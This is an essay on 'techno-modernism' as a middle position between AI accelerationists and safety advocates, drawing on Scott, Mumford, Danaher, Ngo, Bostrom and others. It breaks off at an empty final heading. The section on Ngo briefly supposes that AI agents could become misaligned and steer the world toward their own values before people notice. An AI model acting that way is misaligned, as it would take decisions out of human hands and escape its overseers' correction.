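# Techno-modernism and attitudes toward AI risk and acceleration

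## What is techno-modernism, and where does it come from?

Techno-modernism is a rarely used name for the view that technology can keep improving human life if people choose its direction and correct its harms through knowledge, engineering and institutions. It is a form of techno-optimism, the broader view that technology does or will make the world better on balance. Techno-modernists expect much from future technology but think some of it will be dangerous. In debates about AI, this places them between two better-known camps. Effective accelerationists, whose movement began in 2022, want to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible and with few restraints. People focused on safety want companies to build or release advanced AI no faster than preventing catastrophe allows.

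No organised movement goes by the name techno-modernism, and no writer on AI appears to have adopted it. Where the word occurs, it is a criticism. Reid's *Five Approaches to Technological Metamodernism* compares five programmes for shaping technology around human values, and credits them with moving past both "the naive optimism of early techno-modernism" and the cynicism of some postmodern critics. Reid uses the phrase in passing, and it seems to mean the old trust that better machines would more or less automatically bring better lives. That is nearly the reverse of the view defined above, in which improvement depends on choice and correction. The definition is therefore a reconstruction, based on writers who hold similar views under other names and should not be labelled techno-modernists.

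Some of those other names are easy to confuse. "High-tech modernism" is a scholarly term from an essay by Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, treats it as a way to interpret digitalisation's effects on society, so it describes a social condition, not a set of beliefs. "Techno-humanism" does have adherents, and *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* presents it as an improvement on plain techno-optimism. The "technorealists" were a dozen writers and media commentators who launched a manifesto, mainly about the internet, in March 1998, well before the current dispute about AI. According to World Wide Words' *Technorealist*, they wanted a middle way between accepting every new technology uncritically and opposing it at all costs.

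### Four claims

Spelled out, the outlook comes to this:

1. Technology has improved human life and can continue to.
2. People can choose the direction that technology takes.
3. The dangers of technology are real, and people can meet them with knowledge, engineering and institutions.
4. Human welfare is the measure of success.

The claim about improvement concerns what can happen, not what will, and it depends mostly on choice. Believing that people can choose a direction means rejecting technological determinism, the idea that technology follows a path which human decisions cannot much alter. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how rival groups picture the future of AI, discusses forms of governance that move beyond "deterministic imaginaries" (an imaginary is, roughly, a picture of the future that a group shares and acts on). The paper also notes that new technologies often come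 with modernist stories of progress. People who accept such a story can easily move from "this could go well" to "this is where history is going", but someone who takes choice seriously can accept only the first.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, comes close to holding the hope and the worry together. In *My techno-optimism* he argues that delaying technology carries very high costs, and also that AI differs fundamentally from other technologies and deserves unusual care. (His own programme, d/acc, is to accelerate defensive and decentralising technology.)

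Of the four claims, the one about human welfare seems the easiest to accept, perhaps too easy. A reader who commented on *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* was puzzled by the proposal because techno-optimists already seemed to be humanists. That is a fair point. Many people could accept all four claims and still disagree about every practical question, because the claims don't specify how large a danger must be to justify a given delay. They are mainly useful for excluding the beliefs that technology steers itself, that its dangers are imaginary, and that speed or machine intelligence is worth having for its own sake.

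### The terms of the AI debate

An AI agent, or autonomous AI, is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or code editor, without a person approving each step. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual worry in this literature is the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence that acts on its own and that nobody can stop.

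Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!* traces both the hope and the fear to a 1993 essay in which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within three decades. Vinge expected this to bring a "Singularity", when AI would start improving itself and ordinary human history would end. He thought the result might be delightful or awful, depending on whether machines enhanced human intelligence or displaced it. Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* goes back further, to I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a human-level machine would soon lead to the first superintelligence.

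Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, calls the current version the "San Francisco consensus". *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, a Compact essay by the public-policy researcher Conor McGlynn, reports his summary of it. Within three to five years, Schmidt says, there will be artificial general intelligence that can extend its own capabilities without human input, and it may bring great benefits or human extinction. He compares getting the benefits without the extinction to passing through the eye of a needle. McGlynn observes that "doomers" and "boomers" agree about the promised land but differ over the chances of reaching it.

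### Saint-Simon and the high modernists

The oldest ancestor of techno-modernism, close to a caricature of it, is the religion of progress that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. Saint-Simon believed the progress of the sciences was the only interest uniting humanity, and wanted a "Council of Newton", with 21 members drawn from the "elect of humanity", to direct it. Farrell adds that the economist Friedrich Hayek later described with some glee how this "religion of the engineers" split into feuding sects.

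In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott traces the same faith into the twentieth century. He calls it high modernism, the confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific lines. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he imagines a hall of fame for it that includes Saint-Simon, the architect Le Corbusier, Lenin, the New York planner Robert Moses and the Shah of Iran. High modernism had versions on both the left and the right. Saint-Simon's followers took up its engineering side early, and their journal, *Le Globe*, regularly published articles about a Panama canal, the development of the United States, and vast schemes for energy and transport.

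Scott calls high modernism a "muscle-bound" version of the ordinary belief in scientific and technical progress that accompanied industrialisation in Western Europe and North America from about 1830 to the First World War. He has some sympathy for the ordinary belief. A sixty-year-old in Manchester at the end of the nineteenth century had lived through the growth of the factory system, steam-driven machinery and the railways, and had good reason to expect more advances. High modernists went further in two ways. They extended their ambitions from nature to society, including diet, housing, child rearing and family structure. They also concluded that if science supplies a single right answer to each question, the people who know the science should rule, and those who object should be educated or overruled.

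Scott does not consider utopian hopes dangerous in themselves, however. In his account, the great state-made disasters of the twentieth century also required a state that could use its power without restraint and a civil society too weak to resist.

### The German forests

Scott begins with cases much smaller than Lenin, including the beehive. In old straw hives, the arrangement of brood chambers and honey cells varied, and taking the honey often meant destroying the colony. The modern hive has standard frames and a barrier that keeps the queen out of the honey stores, so the beekeeper can inspect, weigh, enlarge or move it. Scott calls the modern hive "legible" because an outsider can see what is in it and manage it. He does not object to simplification as such. Every map leaves things out, which matters only when its user needs what is missing.

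Scientific forestry, which German states developed from the late eighteenth century, relied on an incomplete picture of the forest. Officials wanted a steady revenue from timber, so they counted wood but not the bark, mushrooms, game, undergrowth or the leaves that villagers fed to animals. Foresters worked out tables that gave the volume of wood in a standard tree at a given age, then changed the forest to fit them. They cleared the mixed woodland and its underbrush and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, all of one age and in straight rows. Workers could now look after the trees by following simple rules, and the treasury could predict its income.

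It worked very well for the first generation of trees, because the spruces were living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up over centuries. The second generation, planted in the depleted soil, did much worse. With the undergrowth and the variety of species gone, the cycle that returned nutrients to the soil had broken down. Pests that specialise in one kind of tree had miles of it to feed on, and storms could flatten stands of trees that were all the same age. Germans called the worst outcomes *Waldsterben*, or forest death. Foresters then tried to restore what the design had removed. They set up nesting boxes for birds and raised ant colonies to release among the trees.

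The accounts left out the things that the wood itself depended on, although the knowledge about spruces was sound as far as it went and nobody involved was a tyrant. The error took about a century to become apparent because a generation of trees takes that long to grow.

### How much of Scott's criticism applies

Some of the criticism of high modernism does not apply to techno-modernism. High modernists were supremely confident in continued linear progress, but a person who thinks that improvement depends on choices cannot be. Correcting harms also does not require the clean slate that the most radical planners wanted. If anything, it suits gradual change, which leaves something to go back to.

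More of this criticism applies to techno-modernism than a sympathiser might like. Measuring success by human welfare doesn't exempt it, because the high modernists did the same. They wanted to improve the human condition, and according to Scott, nineteenth-century governments had come to treat their populations' welfare as an end in itself, not merely as a source of taxes and soldiers.

Correction is the harder case. The foresters did correct their mistakes, with some ingenuity, once they could see them. But they had no reason to look for a whole generation of trees, because everyone watched timber yield and it was excellent. So a policy of correcting harms protects people only if a harm appears soon enough, and in something that somebody is measuring. *Scott's social imagination* (2010), a commentary on the book, traces the problem to the complexity of ecology, social behaviour and cities,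 which all demand locally tailored knowledge that abstract schemes leave out. Scott calls this knowledge *mētis*, the practical skill people acquire by working in a particular place. The four claims allow planners to consult it but do not require them to.

The largest gap is that "People can choose the direction" does not specify who chooses. It could be a parliament, a market, a board of engineers or the Council of Newton, and Scott's criticism applies very differently to each. People disagree about who should choose for AI. Farrell quotes the musician Grimes calling for a "Council of Elrond", made up of the heads of the main AI companies and others who understand the technology, to set policy for it. He contrasts this with a fringe event in Britain, organised by the technology writer Rachel Coldicutt, whose participants wanted AI to work "for eight billion people, not eight billionaires".

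One reply is to leave the choice to markets, and readers have often taken Scott to support this. The introduction to *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* says that he corroborates Hayek and Ludwig von Mises on the failure of central planning, but notes that he took pains to disclaim the affinity. His own text gives a reason for doing so, which is that a private corporation trying to maximise timber would map its forest by the same narrow logic and use what power it had to make the forest match. The corporation does lack the state's claim to a monopoly of force. Markets also replace one planner with many, which is a real safeguard, though a weaker one when all the planners are counting the same thing.

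### Mumford's bribe

The American critic Lewis Mumford had made a different complaint a generation earlier, one that applies even where there is no planner. His *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) divides technology into two traditions. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies on human skill and animal energy and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer. It is weak but durable. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into armies of labourers, soldiers and clerks. It is immensely powerful, but for most of history it had a serious flaw: it depended on people, who sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation had finally removed that flaw.

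He then asked why modern people put up with it, and answered that they receive a "magnificent bribe" in return. Under this arrangement, everyone may have food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that only a few enjoyed before, provided they ask for nothing the system does not supply and accept what it does supply in the required amounts.

The force of Mumford's objection depends on what human welfare includes. If welfare means only goods delivered, the bribe does very well by this measure and there is nothing to correct. If it also includes directing one's own life, as it did for Mumford, a person with this outlook can recognize his objection and act on it. The four claims do not settle which definition to use, and the choice matters a great deal once machines start making decisions that people used to make.

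Mumford later wrote of a "myth of the machine", the belief that technical development is inherently tied to human improvement. McGlynn finds this myth on both sides of today's AI debate and compares it to theodicy, the branch of theology that explains evil without blaming God. Believers credit technology with the benefits and blame the harms on misuse, carelessness or people's failure to adapt. On this view, even the moderate aim of realising the benefits while mitigating the risks concedes too much to the myth, because it treats the benefits as given and the harms as obstacles to them.

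The charge applies to anyone who will only correct a technology and never decline it. It is less clear that it applies to Mumford's moderate opponents in general, because he proposed deliberate corrections himself. He wanted to keep the "genuine advantages" of science-based technology while redesigning cities for walkers, reducing hospital routine in childbirth, and limiting machines to what leaves room for human intervention. His historical thesis is also very broad for an essay of a few pages, and he admitted that it relied on interpretations that nobody had yet rigorously criticised. McGlynn is similarly careful about his evidence. He lists falling rates of marriage, friendship and communal life in advanced societies, then says there is no clear causal link from particular technologies to these trends.

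### Up-wingers, ecomodernists and progress studies

While some writers criticized the belief in progress, others extended it. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, also known as FM-2030, published *Upwingers: A Futurist Manifesto* in 1973. He argued that left and right both accept the basic human predicament and merely try to improve life within it, while up-wingers accept no predicament as permanent. Thomas, an avowed opponent, calls this a view from nowhere and mainly objects that up-wing thinkers treat technology as a way out of political and ethical dispute. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska have since applied "up" and "down" to present-day policy, contrasting "proactionary" up-wingers with "precautionary," environmentally minded down-wingers.

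Techno-modernism, as defined here, shares the direction of up-wing politics but not its limitlessness. It relies on institutions to meet dangers, so it cannot also hope to leave politics behind. The two also differ over what counts as success. Thomas cites the scholar Dan Zimmer, who finds that up-wing thinkers made intelligence their cardinal virtue and came to see human beings as a tool for life to escape its biological limits. Anyone who goes that far no longer measures success by human welfare. A harder objection comes from Thomas's own side. If, as he holds, people often cannot predict or control the effects of technology, then choosing a direction may be partly an illusion. The best answer is probably that steering depends less on foresight than on the ability to notice and reverse mistakes, which returns to the earlier point about the slow forests.

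The *Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), written by a group of scholars and environmentalists, applied the modernist case to the environment. It argued for "decoupling" human prosperity from damage to nature through intensive farming on less land, dense cities, and abundant clean energy, including nuclear power. The manifesto is perhaps the nearest thing to a worked example of the techno-modernist outlook, because it proposes more technology, of a chosen kind, as the cure for a real danger that technology did much to cause. Critics doubt both the cure and the people offering it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Greed meets green*, on ecomodern ambitions in Asia and the Pacific, warns that disruptive technologies threaten potentially irreversible damage even when their promoters claim the opposite, and asks how the public can regain control over the decisions.

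Progress studies is the newest related movement. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen called for it in a 2019 magazine essay, as a field that would examine why progress happens and how to get more of it. Much of the writing around it tries to explain why the old confidence faded, and the explanations point to different remedies. James Pethokoukis partly blames precaution. *Accelerating to Where?*, a review of his work in The New Atlantis, reports his argument that after the anti-nuclear turn a frenzy of regulation made it hard to build reactors, high-speed rail and supersonic aircraft. The natural remedy is to regulate less. Crawford, in *How technocracy made us doubt progress*, a chapter of his *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, blames the planners. He argues that technocracy tied progress to authoritarian control, and society rebelled against both. If he is right, the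 remedy is to separate the two, which is very close to modernism without the high modernists.

A third account, Danco's *Progress, Postmodernism and the Tech Backlash*, draws on the management writer Peter Drucker's view that the twentieth century exchanged "progress" for "innovation". Progress happened because humans moved forward, whereas innovation is a leap that may fail, and whoever leaps accepts responsibility for the risk. On this point a techno-modernist agrees with Drucker's innovators rather than the Victorians. But Danco also thinks something was lost in the exchange. He writes that a modernist looking at Uber sees the same car moving at the same speed in the same traffic, and wonders what has improved. He quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who asked in 2011 how to measure the difference between progress and mere change. The claim that technology has improved human life depends on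 some answer to that question.

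## Does the record of technology justify confidence in further progress?

Thiel's question has a fairly clear answer for child mortality, since few people would call its decline mere change. At 1990 death rates, 93.5 of every 1,000 children born alive would die before their fifth birthday. By 2024 the figure had fallen to 37.4, according to UNICEF's *Child survival*.

Based on figures like these, the argument from the record is that people should expect technology to keep helping them live longer and become less poor, because it has done so for generations, often while somebody was predicting disaster.

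Extreme poverty has also fallen. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for what money buys in each country. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that about 60% of the world's population fell below that line in 1950 and about 10% does now, though he had to extrapolate the early figures, which are quite uncertain. The number of extremely poor people fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*.

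Global life expectancy has risen by more than 20 years since 1950 for both sexes, reaching 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men in 2023, according to the Global Burden of Disease study, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*. The study found that life expectancy had fully recovered from the pandemic. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that the pandemic at its peak reversed nearly a decade of gains, and that overall life expectancy in 2023 was still a little below its 2019 level.

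The last ten years look worse than the long run. Child mortality fell by 3.9% a year from 2000 to 2015, but by only 1.5% a year from 2015 to 2024. The extreme poverty rate has not changed since 2019. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 243 million fewer people would be in extreme poverty today if the rate had kept falling at its 2000–2013 pace, as a simple extension of the trend would have predicted. If countries stay on their present paths, Mahler expects the extreme poverty rate to rise to about 15% by 2050.

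A shortage of inventions does not seem to explain the slowdown. Proven, low-cost measures such as vaccines and skilled care at birth could prevent most of the 4.9 million child deaths that still occur each year, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). Mahler lists 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050, and all but ten of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption.

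It is also hard to say how much of the earlier improvement was due to technology. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), a report by UN IGME, the United Nations group that estimates child deaths, attributes the gains since 1990 to decades of investment in immunisation, health services, newborn care and nutrition. Vaccines are a technology, but getting them to villages is mostly a matter of organisation. The World Bank attributes the fall in poverty largely to economic growth in East and South Asia. Technology probably determined how much improvement was possible, while institutions determined how much of it people received. This is a problem for anyone who thinks invention is enough, but less so for techno-modernists, who expect progress to depend on choices.

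### Weak and strong techno-optimism

The record supports more or less confidence depending on what the optimist is claiming. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. In its strongest form, good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. In its weakest form, good may prevail by a small margin, and technology is important but not decisive.

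Danaher breaks the argument for techno-optimism into four premises: certain facts hold about the present or future, those facts should be judged by certain values, the good probably prevails by those values, and technology plays a key role in this. Someone who accepts the figures on child mortality can still reject the other three premises.

Optimism as Danaher defines it also requires more than improvement, because the good must outweigh the bad. If life were mostly bad and everyone got one extra ice cream a week, the world would be better, but Danaher sees no grounds there for optimism. The fall in child deaths is worth vastly more than ice cream, but it is still evidence of improvement, and showing that good now outweighs bad takes a separate argument. Techno-modernism is a weaker claim in this respect, since it holds only that technology can keep improving human life.

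Some critics dispute the values behind the case for progress, for instance by preferring a simple life to a rich choice of consumer goods. Optimists such as Steven Pinker respond by citing so many measures, including health, wealth, education and rights, that a critic has to either accept that things are good or reject every measure. Other critics point out that people get used to improvements and soon want more. Danaher accepts this for subjective happiness but not for every benefit. People may get used to a bigger house, but surviving malaria as a child is a lasting benefit.

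The environmental objection is harder to answer. Aluminium drinks cans weighed 85 grams when manufacturers introduced them in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Optimists cite this as a sign that growth needs ever fewer materials. Critics reply that total aluminium use matters more than the weight of one can, and that total resource use has mostly kept rising.

Danaher considers the charge of irrationality the most serious. Nobody can reliably predict which technologies will appear or what they will do, and past progress was uneven, with long quiet periods and some lucky breaks. He calls this objection unassailable in a sense and therefore gives up strong optimism about the future, but he adds that it counts equally against confident pessimism.

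Danaher defends a modest optimism based on human agency. He argues that good outcomes are possible, that they depend partly on what people do together, and that believing this makes people more likely to act. He draws on studies of patients with HIV and breast cancer, in which those who believed they could influence their situation tended to do better. The step from patients to civilisations seems weak. A hopeful patient may feel less stress and take better care of herself, but a society that is hopeful about technology may also skip precautions. Danaher partly anticipates this by ruling out the belief that everything will be fine without effort. His conclusion also doesn't need the medical studies, because people who think a problem is hopeless are unlikely to build institutions to solve it.

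He is more specific than most optimists about what those institutions must do. A society needs ways to generate ideas, choose among them and turn the chosen ones into working technology. Markets select for what is profitable, democracies for what is popular, scientific institutions for what survives testing, and regulators for what fits the rules. None of them selects directly for what is good for people, but judging by the record, together they seem to have done tolerably well so far.

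### More inventions, or better lives?

In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith distinguishes two kinds of techno-optimism. The "positive" kind, in the economist's sense of a claim about fact, is the belief that there is a lot of useful technology left to discover. The "normative" kind is the belief that new technology will make the world better. Smith is confident, for example, that autonomous drones will improve enormously over the next decade, but he expects people to use them mostly for war.

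He gives different reasons for the two beliefs. He expects more discoveries because inventors capture only a small part of the benefit of their work. Copycats and later innovators get the rest, so societies do too little research and could discover much more if they funded it. But this doesn't show that the discoveries will be good for anyone. For that, he relies on the moral view that people should have as much choice as possible, and on the political expectation that societies will generally come to use their new powers in ways that leave individuals freer. He admits that China's digital surveillance is a hard test of that expectation.

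Smith also distinguishes passive optimists, who think progress will come whatever people do, from active optimists, who think it depends on the right policies. He mostly considers himself an active optimist, and techno-modernism is also active in this sense.

In one of Smith's examples, a small band of people lives off a grove of fruit trees. They learn to cook and eat the seeds, which used to grow into new trees, and for a while they eat better. Then the trees start to die out. They could stop cooking seeds, but Smith prefers that they learn to plant some. As with the German forests, though, they have to make the correction in time, and they can't know from the general record of progress whether they will.

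### From technology in general to one technology

Even if technology has been good on balance, a particular technology may not be. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the policy newsletter Slow Boring, calls the failure to see this the "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy". He agrees that technological progress has probably done more than anything else to improve human life, but he rejects the inference that every instance of it is therefore good. He had abandoned several drafts on the subject because he worried that nobody really made this inference. Then the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that seemed to Yglesias to prove that someone did.

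Yglesias points out that makers and sellers of fentanyl have become much more productive over the past decade, and that this has been terrible. He considers matches a good invention but not cigarettes. Like Pethokoukis, he regrets the turn against nuclear power, but he doesn't want shops to sell nuclear weapons. He notes that most technology is useful only because safeguards and coordinating mechanisms surround it.

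The societies that cut child mortality also tested drugs, inspected food and regulated factories. Their record is therefore evidence for technology combined with safeguards, and it doesn't show how technology would have done without them. It also doesn't show that every safeguard was worth having, and the nuclear case suggests that some were not.

One reader replied that Yglesias was attacking a straw man, because techno-optimists don't think all progress is good. The reader said they object to letting activists and officials, who mostly couldn't have invented the technology, decide which progress to allow. This position is better than the one Yglesias attacks, but it concerns who should judge a technology and leaves open whether the technology is good. Even on the first question, few optimists would let the makers of fentanyl decide whether to allow it.

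Optimists could also argue that if most technologies have been good, a new one about which nothing else is known is probably good too. That seems right, except when people do know something else about the technology or when one bad case could outweigh many good ones. Yglesias thinks both exceptions apply to AI. He suggests that if advanced aliens were due to arrive tomorrow, people would be excited and also quite frightened, and the history of useful inventions wouldn't show which feeling was right.

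Building more of what already works is worth distinguishing from developing unfamiliar technology, though writers on progress often defend both together. Another maternity clinic, power line or block of flats may have side effects, but people have seen thousands of them and know roughly what to expect. A technology that changes how states fight, or does the thinking that people used to do, can disrupt arrangements that nobody thought were connected to it. The institutions that normally limit the damage then have to adapt while the change is still happening.

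The record gives much stronger support for expanding what already works than for developing frontier technology. Preventing most of the remaining child deaths, for example, requires more of what health workers already do. A person could accept this, want far fewer obstacles to housing and clean energy, and still want a separate decision about building machines smarter than people. But the distinction is one of degree, and it shouldn't become an excuse for avoiding everything new, since vaccines were once a frontier technology.

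### A thousand harmless technologies

A rule associated with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can quantify how much a clean record proves. Suppose, for illustration, that people have introduced 1,000 technologies and none has caused a civilisational catastrophe. Assume that each technology independently carries the same unknown risk *p*, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before looking at the record (a uniform prior).

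The clean record makes large values of *p* very implausible but leaves small ones in play. Averaging over the values that remain gives a simple formula. After *n* technologies without a catastrophe, the chance that the next *m* also cause none is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

With *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 100, this is 1,001/1,101, or about 91%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9%. That chance is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, for the next technology alone, and about 50% for the next thousand. A long series of inventions can therefore look rather dangerous even when the same record makes each one look safe.

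The 9% does not estimate anything real, because it depends on the prior and on how people count technologies. Another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, would give just under 5%, and electricity could count as one technology or several thousand.

Optimists and pessimists about AI both reject the assumptions, for opposite reasons, and end up having to argue about AI itself. Optimists can object that the uniform prior is absurdly gloomy, because before any evidence it gives even odds that a technology is more likely than not to wreck civilisation. They can also say that the risks are neither equal nor independent, since people learn from each technology how to handle the next, and richer societies cope better with accidents. Pessimists reply that a system that pursues its own goals could be dangerous in ways that a zip or a tin can never was, so even a thousand such inventions provide very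 little evidence about AI.

Another problem is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that came through some process while overlooking those that didn't. *How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024) argues that people remember the eradication of smallpox and the moon landing, but not the many technologies that promised to solve a problem and failed. For example, cancer researchers in the early 1970s hoped to defeat the disease within five years. The book compares the public to gamblers who dream of winning a Porsche, get a free steak, and hurry back to the next draw.

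This bias weakens predictions about how quickly technology will solve a given problem. It affects child mortality figures much less, because they include the children who died as well as those who lived.

Selection bias is more severe when the record is used to judge the risk of human extinction. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to examine the record, so every observer will find a history without human extinction, however large the risk was. Some philosophers call this the anthropic shadow, and they disagree about how much to discount the record because of it. The problem is smaller for disasters that leave many survivors, and near misses also remain visible.

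### Ngo's techno-humanism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that civilisation has avoided nuclear war partly through luck and the courage of people like Vasily Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and Petrov, also a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Ngo thinks that avoiding catastrophe with the next weapon on the scale of nuclear arms will require something more dependable.

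He thinks techno-optimism was the right outlook for nearly all of human history, and that people still underrate what technology and free markets can do. He complains that the RTS,S malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials, including six years because of extra precautions after other regulators had approved it.

But Ngo argues that as technology has grown more powerful, so have its worst uses. Wars can now destroy whole cities. Technology also lets the powerful exploit the weak on a huge scale, and his present-day example is factory farming. A reckless or malicious group might one day release an engineered pandemic. Ngo calls these cracks in techno-optimism but doesn't think they are enough to overturn it, because rich countries fight less often and cheap cultured meat may end factory farming.

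AI changes Ngo's mind about the old optimism, which assumed that people, left free to choose, would push the world towards what they value. If artificial agents make more and more of the decisions, the world will be pushed towards what the agents value. Ngo thinks the most likely outcome is good, with AIs acting as something like wise teachers, but they could also turn out to be misaligned, and people might not notice in time. The record of technology offers little guidance on this, because humans made the decisions in all the earlier cases.

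Ngo's alternative is techno-humanism, a term he borrows from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It keeps the enthusiasm for technology but gives priority to understanding what people value and how technology can serve it. This would include studying the motivations of AI systems, experimenting with prediction markets and new voting systems, and finding ways to check knowledge that AIs produce. Ngo compares civilisation to a teenage driver in an already accelerating car, who needs good steering and brakes more than extra speed.

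Ngo takes seriously that delaying technological progress can lead to millions of deaths, while recklessness could destroy some fraction of humanity's whole future. A direct comparison of the two always favors protecting the future, and Ngo distrusts the calculation for that reason, since people have used similar reasoning to justify tyranny. He would rather have optimists and techno-humanists cooperate where they can, because he thinks they mostly disagree about which steps should come first.

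But techno-humanism needs progress in areas where the record is much less impressive. Ngo himself counts political decision-making among the things that have been hardest to improve. He is somewhat encouraged by economics and evolutionary biology, which found simple ideas behind very complicated systems, and by Wikipedia, which worked far better than expected. These are good examples, but none involves a government learning to make wiser decisions.

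## How does it propose to deal with dangerous technology?

If some new technologies will be dangerous, people need a rule for what to do before they know which ones. The best-known candidates are the precautionary principle, the proactionary principle and differential technological development. Differential technological development fits techno-modernism best, because it assumes people can influence which technologies arrive first.

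### Three rules for acting under uncertainty

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and has a mild and a strict form. Governments adopted the mild form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strict form, which a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin endorsed in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict form rules out every option, including caution, because holding back is risky too. A regulator who delays a good drug harms patients just as one who approves a bad drug does. Buterin similarly complains in *My techno-optimism* that bioethicists too often treat twenty deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000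 deaths from delayed treatment as a statistic.

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a replacement for the precautionary principle. He values the freedom to innovate so highly that he puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities that would be lost, and keep any restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. The principle works well for technologies whose failures people can survive and learn from. It is also less permissive than it sounds. Because it takes into account the size of a harm as well as its probability, someone who applied it to a 1% chance of human extinction could end up supporting very heavy restrictions.

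In 2002, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, set out the idea of differential technological development: people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against dangers from nature or from other technologies. Bostrom focused on the order in which technologies arrive, while More and the Wingspread group were mainly concerned with whether a given activity should go ahead.

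DNA synthesis shows how the rules differ. Buterin points out that a person can design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the DNA within five days. Under strict precaution, laboratories would have to prove that no customer could assemble a pathogen before they took any orders. Under More's rule, they could keep taking orders until someone showed that a restriction would do more good than harm. A government that followed Bostrom would pay for order screening, air filters and faster vaccines now, and try to delay the riskiest synthesis methods until these defenses were ready. This approach takes more work than the other two and requires someone to predict roughly what is coming.

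### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are ones with mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. As an example, he imagines that physicists had found an easy way to release nuclear energy, such as passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Anyone with a grudge could then have destroyed a city.

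The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can solve the worst problems between states, and human motives vary so widely that at least a few people would use a terrible weapon. Devastation means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Besides murderous individuals, the cause could be a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a cheap and useful product whose slight harms add up to devastation over billions of uses.

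Bostrom considers four remedies. He thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic and that slowing selected technologies would only partly help. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone to succeed. That leaves policing good enough to stop individuals before they act, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "freedom tag", worn by everyone, that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He recognises that a tyrant could use the same system. He argues only that if the urn of possible inventions holds a certain kind of black ball, a civilisation without such powers won't survive it.

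Black balls resemble the "recipes for ruin" that worry Nielsen (2024) in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. These are simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects that people will eventually discover some if present institutions continue, and sooner with superintelligence. He admits that this is partly intuition and that intuitions depend on training, which in his case was in physics. He suspects that many economists lack the sense physicists and chemists have of how much remains hidden in matter. Admiral William Leahy, who knew explosives well, predicted that the Hiroshima bomb would never go off, and it consisted of two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry.

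Nielsen then weakens the urn comparison by pointing out that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on the surroundings and on the order in which people develop things. A pathogen that would kill one population may do nothing to another that is immune. Long-range missiles matter less if an effective shield already exists. The colour of a ball therefore depends partly on which balls came out before it. This means people could reduce the danger by developing defences first, as well as by watching one another.

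But Nielsen also allows for "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technology people have built. He takes seriously the possibility that some easily made, self-replicating nanotechnology would be one. A cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth would also qualify, though he considers that far-fetched. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the research that leads to it, which would make Bostrom's unpleasant list of remedies relevant again.

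Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is very close to the techno-modernist hope for steady correction. That hope fails with a dominant recipe, because a single incorrect decision would be enough to cause catastrophe.

### Buterin's programme

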